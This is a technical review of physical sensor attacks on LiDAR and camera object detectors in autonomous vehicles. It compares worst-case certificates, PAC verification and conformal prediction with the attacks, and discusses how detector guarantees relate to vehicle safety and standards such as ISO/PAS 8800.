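A camera could still capture an object that an attacker has erased from the LiDAR scan, but whether that helps depends on how the detector combines its sensors. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey, describes how spoofing leads to a collision. The LiDAR part of the system misses the object, and if the fusion step relies mainly on LiDAR, the final list of boxes omits it too. To cause a crash, the attack must also continue without long gaps as the vehicle approaches the object.

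In Jin and colleagues' distance test, the three fusion detectors generally lost less precision than the two that used only LiDAR. CLOCs did worst of the three fusion detectors. Jin and colleagues attribute this to its loose form of fusion, which combines the two sensors only at the stage of candidate boxes.

That test covered only the mildest attack. When Jin and colleagues removed a car's points outdoors, they ran PointPillars, which has no camera input, so the result doesn't show whether a detector that also used a camera would still have detected the car. Sato and colleagues expect fusion to help but consider it far from sufficient, because advanced self-driving vehicles rely heavily on LiDAR and cameras have weaknesses too.

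### Matching attacks to certificates

The table compares these attacks with the nearest certificates. COMMIT's published certificates cover a car that turns or is further away, but the smoothing bound behind them applies to any small change in the points or pixels.

| Attack | Change to the input | Nearest certificate | Covers the change? | Covers the detector? | Covers the size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
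| Moving points in a recorded scan | Points shift | Smoothing, as in COMMIT | Yes | Yes, if smoothed | Only 0.59 m in total |
| Adding or deleting points in a recorded scan | Number of points changes | PointCert | Yes | No, classifiers only | Up to 50 points |
| Laser injection | About 1,000 false points | PointCert | Yes | No | No |
| Laser removal | Nearly all points in a wedge disappear | PointCert | Yes | No | No |
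| Interference: distance errors | Every point shifts by up to 10 cm | 3DCertify | Yes | No, classifiers only | No, about 2 cm |
| Interference: injection | More than 16,000 false points | PointCert | Yes | No | No |
| Interference: sensor switched off | No scan | None | No | No | No |
| Object on or near a car | Some points appear, others disappear behind the object | PointCert | Yes | No | If the object is small or far away |
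| LiDAR attack on a fusion detector | Points change, image doesn't | Smoothing, as in COMMIT | Small movements only | Yes, if smoothed | Only 0.59 m in total |

Distance errors come closest to falling inside a certificate. For a car 4.0 m long, 3DCertify's certificates for interval-trained classifiers would cover shifts of about 2.3 cm, roughly a quarter of the 10 cm error.

Smoothing works for complete detectors, but Huang and colleagues' main settings limit the total movement of all the points (measured as an L2 norm) to 0.59 m. If all 100,000 points in a scan move equally, each can move only about 2 mm. Covering 10 cm per point would require a total of 0.1 × √100,000 ≈ 32 m. With the same number of samples, this would require noise with a standard deviation of about 13 m, which would make the scan unrecognisable.

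A few large movements can also exceed the limit. In Lee and colleagues' version of the attack that shifts points behind an object, each point moves by 1 to 3 m, so moving a single point is enough to exceed it. The same limit applies to a fusion detector when the attacker doesn't change the image. The bound doesn't cover points that disappear.

Voting methods handle points that appear or disappear, but spoofing attacks now change far more points than these methods can tolerate. Even with a unanimous vote, PointCert needs more than 2,000 groups to tolerate 1,000 added points, and at most a tenth of those groups would contain any of a car's 200 points. Tolerating 16,000 added points would take so many groups that each would have only about three points from the whole scene.

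Among physical attacks, only those that use objects sometimes change few enough points to fall within a certified limit. The ball in the backdoor attack has a radius of 0.4 m. A LiDAR with 32 beams spread evenly over 40°, measuring every 0.2° as it turns, would get about 65 points from the ball at 10 m and 4 at 40 m. Beyond about 12 m, the ball would change fewer than 50 points, the number for which PointCert has certified classifiers. However, no version of PointCert works for a detector on a full scan.

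### Why no certificate can cover complete removal

Larger certificates would not solve the removal problem. Suppose an attacker can erase everything in a 20° wedge of a scan, and two scans of the same road differ only in that one has a pedestrian in that wedge. After the attack, the two scans are identical, so a detector that uses only a single scan must give the same output for both.

If an attack makes the sensor data from a road with a pedestrian identical to the data from an empty road, any answer the detector gives is wrong for one of the two. It therefore can't be certified both to find the pedestrian and to raise no false alarm, however it is built or trained. Switching off a sensor creates the same problem for the entire scene.

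Certifying anything here requires more information or a different property. A camera, a second LiDAR or earlier scans might distinguish the two roads. Alternatively, the detector could also warn when part of its view is blocked. Sato and colleagues note that their removal attacks leave an unusual random pattern of points, which software should be able to recognise, and that the vehicle could then slow down. A verifier could try to prove that the detector always either finds the pedestrian or gives the warning. This guarantee is weaker, but the argument above doesn't rule it out.

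### Defences without a certificate

No one appears to have published a certified defence of a complete LiDAR detector against added or removed points. Researchers have tested the available defences only against particular attacks. The tests that matter most use adaptive attackers, who know the defence and try to get around it.

Lee and colleagues used a simulator to test extra LiDARs as a defense against removal attacks. The vehicle merges the scans from all its sensors, so a second LiDAR can fill in points that the attacker removed from the first. When the attacker shifted up to 400 of the points on another vehicle, a second LiDAR reduced the attack's success rate by about 75%, and a third brought the reduction to 83%. For an attack that removed points across 40° of the view, the reductions were 65% and 83%. The reductions for pedestrians were similar or slightly smaller in most cases, but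 the detector often missed the simulated pedestrians even without an attack.

These tests assume that the attacker reaches only one sensor, but Sato and colleagues see no technical difficulty in attacking several at once with several devices. They also doubt that redundant LiDARs are common, because LiDARs that scan the same area interfere with one another. Lee and colleagues, however, say that many vehicles have LiDARs with overlapping views. The benefit of redundancy therefore depends on the vehicle and on whether the overlap covers the road ahead.

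The defence *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) looks for injected objects by checking whether each cluster of points behaves consistently from one scan to the next. In tests on nuScenes, it caught more than 85% of spoofed objects, with a false positive rate of less than 10%. Even a rate somewhat below 10% could be a serious problem if the vehicle ignored every flagged object, because some of them would be real.

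*Exorcising ''Wraith''* (2023) instead uses the fact that nearby objects should return more points than distant ones. A small added network checks whether each part of a detected object has a plausible number of points for its distance. This defence eliminated at least 70% of the false cars from most of the attacks tested, while the best earlier defence eliminated less than 30%. The paper describes its test against adaptive attackers as preliminary.

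Zhang and colleagues' defence deals with objects that hide a car. It looks in front of the vehicle for a cluster of points that the detector has not recognised as a car. A generative network estimates where the surface of a hidden car would be, and the defence deletes points too far from that surface. The detector then runs again on the cleaned scan.

The defence recovered the car in 88% to 95% of the KITTI scans where an attack had hidden it, depending on the attack and the distance. Processing took less than 0.06 seconds per scan, including detection. An earlier defence that searches for the added points recovered 75% to 88% but needed two to three seconds, which is too slow for a moving vehicle.

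On real roads, the recovery rate was 87% to 93% for a parked saloon car and 80% for a van, with each figure based on only 30 scans. Even if the scans were independent, 27 recoveries in 30 scans would be consistent with a true rate from about 74% to 97%. In simulation, false alarms occurred in at most 2.1% of scans for any of four roadside objects. At ten scans per second, a 2.1% rate would produce a phantom car about every five seconds while the object is in view.

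Zhang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows how the defence works. In their closest test, they trained the defence on two attacks and tested it on the other two, which gave recovery rates of 87% to 92%. When they placed the boards only between the two vehicles, where the boards block part of the target car, the rate was still 87%. In both tests, the attacker was trying to fool the detector, not the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence would look for objects that the surface estimate fails to separate from the car.

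The defence can't help if a laser has erased the car's points and left no cluster, because it starts only when it finds a cluster of points that the detector has failed to recognise. It would also be hard to certify. Its generative network contains several attention layers, and its output determines which points reach the detector, so a proof would have to cover both networks and every combination of points that the defence might delete.

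## What does a probabilistic guarantee say that a worst-case one does not?

A worst-case certificate rules out every failure in the perturbation set, even one that would almost never happen by chance. A probabilistic guarantee allows some failures but limits how common they are. This makes it easier to obtain for full-size detectors but also easy to misread, because a figure such as "95%" can mean three different things.

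When a car is ahead of the vehicle, a randomized smoothing certificate guarantees that no change in the perturbation set makes the smoothed detector lose that car, with a 5% risk that the certificate is wrong because of unlucky noise samples. Probably approximately correct (PAC) verification guarantees that the car stays detected under at least 95% of randomly drawn changes, and a separate confidence level covers the risk of unlucky samples. Conformal prediction enlarges the detector's boxes by a margin measured on earlier scenes, which guarantees that the enlarged box contains the whole car in 95% of similar scenes.

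| | Randomized smoothing | PAC verification | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Every change in the set | Most random changes in the set | Most new scenes |
| Applies to | One scene | One scene | An average over scenes |
| Detector | Smoothed | Original | Original, with larger boxes |
| Meaning of the 5% | Risk of unlucky samples | Share of changes that may fail | Share of scenes that may fail |
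| Holds against an attacker | Yes, within the set | No | No |

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the field, describes the quantity behind PAC verification as the proportion of all possible perturbations that leave the output unchanged. Most robustness research deals with the worst case instead.

### What 3,000 harmless perturbations prove

Suppose an engineer applies 3,000 random perturbations to a scene, and the detector finds the car every time. If a share *p* of all perturbations causes a failure, the probability of 3,000 successes in a row is

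(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5% when *p* is 0.0998%. If the failure share were larger, more than 95% of such tests would show at least one failure. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure share is below about 0.1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples.

The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels, so it works for any detector. But a 0.1% failure rate is not very small for a vehicle. At ten scans per second, if each scan had fresh random noise, a detector with that failure rate would miss the car about once every 100 seconds. Bounding the failure rate at one an hour would take about 108,000 tests without a failure.

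### Why an attacker can still find a failure

Random changes mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose changes that all push the same way. A 640-by-640-pixel colour image has 1,228,800 values. Suppose a detector's score for a car depends only on their average, and each value can change by up to ε. An attacker who lowers every value by ε lowers the average by ε. If the changes are instead independent and uniformly random between −ε and ε, the standard deviation of the average is only ε/1,920.

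Suppose the detector stops detecting the car when the average falls by ε/100. The probability that random noise lowers the average that far, 19 standard deviations, is below 10⁻⁸⁰. No feasible number of random tests would find this failure, although the attacker needs only 1% of the allowed change to cause it. Real detectors are more complicated than an average, but an attacker with access to the network can calculate whether to raise or lower each value.

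A worst-case certificate for pixel noise also covers brightness changes of the same size, but a PAC guarantee for pixel noise doesn't, because independent random noise almost never brightens the whole image. Engineers who want a PAC guarantee for brightness have to sample brightness changes.

### PAC verification of full-size YOLO detectors

In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Zongxin Liu, Zhiming Chi and colleagues apply PAC verification to unmodified medium and large versions of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11. These detectors read 640 by 640 pixel images, with about 150 times as many values as the images in the verification competition's YOLO benchmark. The team reports that the detectors output 25,200 candidate boxes, compared with 845 in the benchmark, and estimates that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory.

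Their method first estimates a range for every number the network outputs. Suppose that across 30,000 random perturbations, a box's centre moves by at most 2 pixels and its confidence changes by at most 0.05. The method uses these as provisional ranges and checks them with 5,000 new perturbations. If the worst of these exceeds a provisional range by 20%, the method widens every range by 20%, to 2.4 pixels and 0.06.

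The new samples determine only one number, the widening factor, so the calculation for 3,000 perturbations applies here too, however many outputs the network has. By that calculation, we can be 99% confident that all outputs stay within their ranges for about 99.9% of random perturbations. Liu, Chi and colleagues use a more cautious formula and claim this for only 99% of perturbations. By their formula, estimating a separate limit for each output would take about a billion samples.

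The second step verifies NMS without sampling. An optimisation program searches for a box that has the right class, enough confidence and enough overlap with the true object everywhere in the ranges. It then checks whether every box of the same class that could make NMS delete this one is also accurate enough. If so, at least one sufficiently accurate box always survives. This is easier than proving that a particular box survives, and takes 4.9 seconds per object on average.

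If the check fails, the program has found outputs within the ranges that would make the object disappear. The network may never produce them, because the ranges include more than its real outputs. The program uses 2,000 more samples to estimate how close the network's outputs come to the bad ones, then removes a region around the bad outputs and repeats the check. One round of this raised the guaranteed IoU by 0.08 to 0.17 on average, but each round adds to the allowed error, so the team stopped after one.

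The final guarantee is that, with 98% confidence, at least 98% of random changes leave the object detected. It takes 37,000 samples per object. The tests used 100 everyday photographs with 527 objects, and changed each pixel value by a random amount of up to 1/255 or 2/255. The table shows how many objects the program certified at an IoU threshold of 0.5, calculated from the published rates, and how many survived a separate test with a million random changes.

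| Detector | Certified, 1/255 | Survived test, 1/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Survived test, 2/255 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 360 | 374 | 313 | 365 | 105–109 s |
| YOLOv8, extra large | 366 | 385 | 333 | 370 | 129–132 s |
| YOLO11, medium | 350 | 363 | 324 | 346 | 58–59 s |
| YOLO11, extra large | 374 | 390 | 325 | 379 | 142–147 s |

The times are for a server with eight graphics processors. Across the eight detectors and both sizes of change, the program certified 85% to 97% of the objects that passed the test. For each detector and size of change, at most five certified objects failed the test. This doesn't contradict their certificates, which allow up to 2% of changes to fail. Liu, Chi and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining objects the detectors missed even in the unchanged photographs. They left out larger changes because those cause failures after very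 few samples.

They also tested 40 images from their own autonomous vehicles, with changes a third as large, and the detector still found every certified object. A version of the method for false objects certified 86% to 92% of the robust cases in ten photographs, depending on the kind of noise.

The team also attacked the detectors. At a threshold of 0.5, the guaranteed IoU differed from the IoU under attack by 0.42 to 0.53 on average. They treat a smaller difference as a sign of a more accurate bound, but they don't report which of the two was higher. Unlike a worst-case bound, a PAC bound can be higher than the IoU under attack. These probably often were, because bounds taken directly from a million random samples differed from the attack's results by even more, 0.47 to 0.62. The attack seems to have pushed the IoU of many boxes far below what the certificates guarantee for random noise.

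Liu, Chi and colleagues estimate that smoothing with very faint noise would need 3.9 billion samples to certify a change of 2/255. That certificate would cover every change with a total ℓ2 size of 2/255, such as one pixel value changing by two brightness steps. The PAC guarantee covers changes of that size in all 1.2 million values at once, but only if the changes are random.

### Are these certificates unsound?

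IoUCert, by Brückner and colleagues, gives worst-case proofs for smaller detectors. They write that the earlier probabilistic verifier in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models", but they give no example alongside the criticism.

PAC certificates are unsound if soundness means never certifying an object that some allowed change could hide. Liu, Chi and colleagues acknowledge that PAC methods can't give deterministic guarantees, and say they aim for robustness to realistic disturbances such as sensor noise, not to attacks. Their certificate guarantees only that failures are rare, so a single failing image doesn't refute it. To do that, a critic would have to draw many new random changes and show that more than 2% of them cause failures. Even then, a few wrong certificates would not be surprising, because a 2% risk for each of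 527 objects allows about ten.

This reply doesn't address a gap in the paper's pseudocode for the NMS step. The pseudocode separates boxes that certainly have the right class from those that only might. It checks whether boxes in the second group could delete one in the first, but not whether boxes in the first group could delete each other.

Suppose two parked cars overlap in the image. Box A fits the first car perfectly. Box B, on the second car, has a higher score and an IoU of 0.47 with A. This exceeds the NMS limit of 0.45 used in the tests, so NMS deletes A. B's IoU with the first car is also 0.47, below the required 0.5, so the detector misses the first car. If both boxes are certain to be classified as "car", the pseudocode ignores B and can still certify the first car. It can also accept a box whose class is uncertain.

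If the team's program follows the pseudocode, some certificates could be wrong even as statistical claims. The test with a million random changes suggests that wrong certificates were rare, but it can't show that the program is correct. The paper's mathematical condition includes boxes such as B, so the error is in the pseudocode and would be easy to fix.

### Enlarging boxes by a calibrated margin

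PAC verification considers changes to one scene, while conformal prediction uses a set of calibration scenes whose true boxes are known. For each scene, the engineer finds the smallest margin that makes the predicted boxes contain the true ones. The engineer then sorts the margins from all the scenes by size.

With 99 calibration scenes and a target of 90%, the engineer uses the 90th smallest margin. A new scene of the same kind needs a margin that is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking. That margin has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the enlarged boxes contain the true ones with that probability. This holds for any network, but a poor detector will need large margins.

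In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) used this method to help a four-legged robot avoid chairs. Their detector, 3DETR, is a transformer that outputs 3D boxes. For each simulated room, they found the margin needed to cover the chairs from every sampled robot position. To cover the chairs in 85% of rooms, they had to enlarge every box by 0.73 m on each side.

The 85% from the ranking argument is an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate may be lower for the set an engineer has. Dixit and colleagues therefore chose a slightly larger margin, so that the 85% holds with 99% confidence for their own set. With 400 rooms, for example, they would use the 357th smallest margin instead of the 341st.

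In a later test with 30 arrangements of chairs, a real robot avoided a collision in 90% of them. The enlarged boxes didn't block its path completely because it combined views as it moved, treating a place as occupied only if the boxes from every view so far covered it. Combining views this way preserves the guarantee, which applies to all the sampled positions in a room at once, but assumes that the obstacles don't move.

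A margin of 0.73 m would be a problem on a road. Added to a perfectly placed box around a car 4.0 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, it would make the box about 5.5 m long and 3.3 m wide, nearly as wide as a 3.5 m lane. The enlarged box's IoU with the true box would be only about 0.2. This margin comes from chairs in rooms, so a driving detector would need its own, but the example shows that a box can contain an object and still fail the usual accuracy tests.

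Coverage can also leave out the objects a detector misses. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) reports that, among signals the detector found, a calibrated margin increased the share completely inside their 2D boxes from 10.6% to 92.1%. If a detector finds 80% of signals and 90% of those are completely inside their boxes, only 72% of all signals are covered.

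An average can hide failures on rare objects too. If 90% of objects are cars and 10% are pedestrians, boxes that contain every car and no pedestrian still have 90% coverage. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) therefore describes calibrating each class separately. It also divides the allowed error equally among the four coordinates of a 2D box. The same rule would divide a 10% allowed error among the seven numbers of a 3D box, leaving about 1.4% for each, which requires larger margins. Dixit and colleagues avoid this by using one margin for the whole scene.

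Better detection scores don't guarantee smaller boxes after calibration adds a margin. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) compares two detectors that needed similar margins, but one predicted larger boxes to begin with and so ended up with much larger ones.

### When the scene changes or someone attacks

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new scene could just as well have been one of the calibration scenes. Even a robot's own movements can break this assumption. Dixit and colleagues also tried calibrating on an average over rooms and robot positions, which gave a margin of only 0.02 m for the same 85% target. With it, the robot mistook part of a chair for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. A margin changes the robot's route, so the robot sees the chairs from positions that were rare in the calibration data. Requiring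 the margin to work from every sampled position solved this problem.

A change of weather or city could have a similar effect on a vehicle. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) studied the confidence scores of camera and LiDAR 3D detectors, not conformal margins. They report that standard corrections make the scores more reliable on familiar data but don't adapt when conditions change. Their own method, which adjusts the scores according to how familiar the detector's internal features are, did better in both cases but doesn't restore a conformal guarantee.

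An attacker deliberately creates scenes unlike the calibration data, yet average coverage may barely change. If 1% of scenes are under attack and the boxes fail in all of them, 90% coverage falls only to 89.1%. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) notes that attacks often cause a significant loss of coverage.

An engineer can include attacked examples in the calibration data. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) found that the strength of these attacks predictably controls coverage, and that one suitable strength can keep coverage near its target for a range of later attacks. But the guarantee can become useless if the attacks are strong. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested image classifiers that output a set of possible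 labels. Under a strong attack, the sets still contained the right label often enough, but only because they included nearly every label, which for a detector would be equivalent to outputting a box that fills the road.

Worst-case verification can restore the guarantee against any attack within a stated set. If a verifier proves that no allowed change can move any face of a box by more than 20 cm, adding 20 cm to the margin on every side is enough. Jeary and colleagues combine verification with conformal prediction to recover coverage under attack. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose output can't change much faster than their input. It also calculates how far the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction could fall under attacks of any given size. Applying either approach to a full-size LiDAR detector would require a worst-case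 bound on its boxes, which PAC verification and ordinary conformal prediction don't need.

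## What does a detector's certificate say about the vehicle's safety?

A typical certificate shows that a stated set of changes to one recorded scan or image can't make the detector lose or misplace one object. To conclude that the vehicle won't hit that object, an engineer also has to show that the detector works in scenes nobody has recorded, that it keeps working from one frame to the next, and that the braking and steering software can handle the errors the certificate still allows. Researchers have proved parts of this for simpler tasks, such as keeping a car in its lane, but apparently not for a vehicle that relies on a 3D detector.

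### From a recorded frame to a drive

Engineers compute certificates on recorded or simulated scenes where they know the true box, but every scene on the road is new. ISO/IEC (2023) notes in its standard on formal methods for neural networks that such a guarantee holds only for the tested sample.

Certifying a random sample of scenes lets an engineer estimate how many other scenes are robust. If a verifier certifies 950 of 1,000 scenes drawn at random from a vehicle's usual routes, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 93% of all scenes on those routes are robust in the same sense. But the estimate doesn't identify the fragile scenes, and an attacker can wait for one. It also stops applying if the routes or the weather change.

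Running the verifier on the vehicle wouldn't solve the problem, even if it were fast enough, because nobody knows the true box there. The verifier could prove only that small changes to the input leave the detector's output the same. If the detector has missed a pedestrian, the proof would mean that it still misses the pedestrian under those changes.

Driving also depends on many consecutive scans. Suppose a vehicle records 100 scans as it approaches a parked car, and a verifier certifies 95 of them. The certified rate is 95% whether the other five are scattered along the approach or come one after another because the car is at an awkward angle. But if the five are consecutive, the detector could miss the car for half a second at ten scans per second.

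Even if every frame is certified, tracking software can misjudge a car's speed, because it estimates speed from changes in position and the position error can change between frames. An IoU of at least 0.5 allows the box around a 4 m car to be 1.33 m too far forward or back. If the box is 1.33 m too far away in one scan and 1.33 m too close in the next, a tenth of a second later, the car appears to have approached by 2.67 m, at a speed of 27 m/s. For a car 30 m ahead, this gives a time to collision of about 1.1 seconds, although the true gap hasn't changed. Measuring the change over half a second would reduce the false speed to about 5 m/s, but the tracker would be slower to detect real braking.

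Most certificates for detectors also do not cover phantom obstacles, which can cause harm even when the vehicle is standing still. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an attack that prevents a vehicle stopped at a red light from ever moving off, so that it blocks the junction.

### Fifteen metres in half a second

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), can brake at 6 m/s², and a stationary car blocks its lane. The vehicle needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 m to stop, so if it starts braking 85 m away, it stops 10 m short of the car. If the detector fails to detect the car for half a second at that point, the vehicle travels another 15 m before it starts braking, and it hits the car at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h).

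Losing a car moving at the same speed does less harm, because the gap stays the same unless that car brakes. Emergency braking systems therefore often use the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A system that brakes at 6 m/s² when this time falls to 1.2 seconds can prevent a collision at closing speeds of up to 14.4 m/s, if the car ahead holds its speed. Braking half a second later lowers that limit to 8.4 m/s.

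In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated both a system with this 1.2-second threshold and an adaptive cruise control that stays at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. They ran six kinds of driving scenario 120 times each without interference, then repeated them with errors added to the detector's output. The errors imitate the effects of objects that an attacker places near the road, but the team didn't attack the LiDAR or the detector itself.

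| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Car ahead disappears for more than 0.4 s | Collisions in 27.3% of highway runs; braking starts 0.6 s late on average |
| Phantom obstacle | Emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs |
| Distance overestimated by 20% | Braking starts 0.5 s late on average; time to collision falls below 1 s in 18.7% of runs |
| Distance underestimated | Emergency braking 46.2% more frequent |
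| Detection flickers from frame to frame | Braking switches on and off in 52.4% of runs, and in 61.2% when another car cuts in |

There were no collisions in highway following without the added errors. The collisions after a disappearance happened once the detector had found the car again. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its danger assessment. In 72.6% of the cases where a phantom triggered emergency braking, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

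Ganiuly and colleagues conclude that how long an error persists matters more than its size in metres. Their results can't quite establish this, because a 0.4-second disappearance and a 20% distance error have no common scale. But the results do suggest that engineers could improve how they report certificates for driving by giving the longest run of consecutive uncertified frames alongside the certified rate. At highway speed, five such frames in a row would be a warning sign regardless of the overall certified rate.

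The team also tested safeguards in the controller. Requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking reduced false braking by 63.7%. Slowing down when detections became unstable cut highway collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs, but journeys took 6.8% longer. At ten scans per second, the three-frame rule delays braking for a real obstacle by 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 6 m. The rule also fails against an attacker who can keep a phantom object in place for three frames.

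The exact percentages need some caution because the results without interference contradict each other. The lowest time to collision in those runs was 1.6 seconds, yet emergency braking, which should start only at 1.2 seconds, occurred in 6.1% of them. The paper also gives a maximum emergency braking of 6.0 m/s² in those runs, but later reports that 4.8% of cases exceeded 6.5 m/s². It doesn't name the simulator or the detector, which makes the results hard to check.

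### Contracts between the detector and the controller

Another approach starts from the controller and works out which detector errors it can tolerate. In the example with the stationary car, the vehicle needs 75 m to stop. Suppose the detector finds the car in every scan and never places it more than 2 m too far away. The vehicle can then safely wait to brake until the reported distance is 80 m or less. Of the extra 5 m, 2 m covers the detector's error and 3 m covers the distance travelled between scans. If the detector may also miss five scans in a row, the vehicle has to start braking 15 m earlier, at a reported distance of 95 m.

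Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, call such a statement of tolerable errors a perception contract. Let *x* be the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings, such as its speed and the gap ahead. Write *h*(*x*, *e*) for what the perception system reports in environment *e*, *g* for the controller, and *f* for the vehicle's motion, which gives the next state. The contract M(*x*) is the set of reports that the controller must be able to handle in state *x*. For a set R of safe states, the contract has to meet two conditions:

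Conformance: *h*(*x*, *e*) is in M(*x*), for every *x* in R and every environment *e* considered

Correctness: *f*(*x*, *g*(*y*)) is in R, for every *x* in R and every report *y* in M(*x*)

The first condition means that the real errors stay within the contract, and the second means that no error within the contract can take the vehicle out of R. If both hold, a vehicle that starts in R stays there.

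Correctness doesn't involve the perception network, so engineers can often prove it with established methods from control theory. A detector's certificate could help prove conformance, once an engineer converts its IoU into metres. But the certificate covers only chosen changes to recorded scenes, while conformance has to hold for every state in R and everything the sensors might record there.

According to Miao and colleagues, researchers have used perception contracts to verify camera-based lane keeping, the automated landing of a drone and formation flight. For lane keeping, they built the contract from data and analysed the control program to prove that the car stays in its lane if the perception errors stay within the contract. They could only test on examples whether the errors do stay within it. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes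 a related safety proof for a small racing car on a track, based on a physical model of its LiDAR. The paper criticises such work for not allowing for differences between the model and real sensor data. None of these tasks requires boxes around other road users.

A contract is hard to use while driving, because the vehicle doesn't know its true state. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract with a program that takes each report and estimates all the states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of those states were the true one. If the reported gap is 40 m and the error can be up to 5 m, the controller brakes as it would for a gap of 35 m.

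They prove that this keeps the vehicle safe if the contract conforms and if any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. The second condition makes sense for braking, because braking hard enough to avoid a near car is also enough to avoid a distant one. It is doubtful for steering, because turning right keeps a car near the left edge of its lane from leaving it, but could push a car near the right edge out.

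Miao and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA simulator on a car that used cameras to follow its lane and keep its distance. They combined three roads, six weather conditions and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. The car safely completed all 54 with perfect perception, 9 with the real networks, and 42 with the correction. The corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average.

How well the correction worked depended heavily on the steering controller. Without it, each controller was unsafe in 15 scenarios. The correction made all 15 safe with one controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third, although all three used the same perception networks. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to a lack of conformance. They had trained another neural network to estimate the possible states, and its estimates included the true state for only 91.2% of new data. The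 theorem assumes 100%, so it gives no guarantee for the system they tested. The tests covered fog and rain but no attacks.

### Checking perception while driving

A runtime monitor checks for signs of error as the vehicle drives. It can compare frames, because a car tracked for several seconds shouldn't vanish in a tenth of a second unless something blocks the view. Keeping the lost car on the list of tracked objects for a short time would avoid having to start tracking it again from scratch, which delayed braking in Ganiuly and colleagues' simulations. But this check can't help if the detector never found the car.

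A monitor can also compare sensors. Lee and colleagues describe a defence that uses a pair of cameras to confirm objects in the LiDAR data, and LiDAR to confirm objects the cameras detect. When the sensors disagree, the vehicle still has to decide whether to brake. Suppose the camera and the LiDAR each miss 1% of cars and each report a phantom in 1% of empty scenes, and their errors are independent. If the vehicle brakes when either sensor reports a car, it misses only 0.01% of cars but brakes for phantoms in about 2% of empty scenes. If it waits for both sensors to agree, it misses about 2% of cars but brakes for phantoms in only 0.01% of empty scenes. The real benefit is smaller because fog or an attacker can affect both sensors at once.

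Engineers can write a monitor's rules as formal specifications and generate the monitoring program from them. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents one such system, FAME, as a safety net that keeps the AI's output within fixed limits whatever happens inside the network. Such rules are far simpler than a neural network, so proving that a program follows them is much easier than verifying a detector. But output within the limits can still be wrong, since an empty list of objects satisfies every rule about how large or fast a car may be.

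### What the safety standards ask for

Three automotive standards apply to a detector in a road vehicle. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as hardware faults. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. It applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings from sensors and algorithms. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI.

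ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), sets no detailed technical requirements for reaching an acceptable level of risk. According to its introduction, setting such requirements is impossible because the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. Each project has to build its own assurance argument, a structured case that the vehicle's AI components are safe enough.

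*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists what ISO/PAS 8800 requires for verification. Developers must provide evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements, and grounds for confidence that it does nothing unintended. They must test the whole system and any parts that can run alone, and set pass/fail criteria for every test of a part. The listed requirements do not include a formal proof, and no heading in ISO/PAS 8800 mentions formal verification.

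Hawkins also works through an example, a camera-based detector for stop signs. The analysis starts with the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable, and takes into account the camera's frame rate and the vehicle's stopping distance. It arrives at three requirements:

- The detector must find a stop sign in the correct place in 95% of frames within 80 m.
- Where there is no sign, it must report none in more than 99% of frames.
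- It must place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

The second requirement shows how much safety depends on the rest of the vehicle. At ten frames per second, an error in 1% of frames means a false stop sign every ten seconds on average. If the vehicle reacts only to three false detections in a row, and the errors are independent, the rate falls to about one every 28 hours. But the errors may not be independent, because an advertising board that looks like a stop sign would fool the detector in many consecutive frames.

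In this example, Hawkins requires an average precision of at least 0.90 across stated levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. Part of the evidence comes from DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification. The chosen detector met the target up to a haze level of 0.5. ISO/PAS 8800 thus allows formal evidence, but an average precision of 0.90 doesn't show that the detector will detect any particular sign.

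*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies a gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves in some conditions but can ask a person to take over. Certificates have the same problem. An engineer cannot tell whether a guaranteed IoU of 0.5 is enough without knowing how many metres of error the controller can tolerate, and for how many frames.

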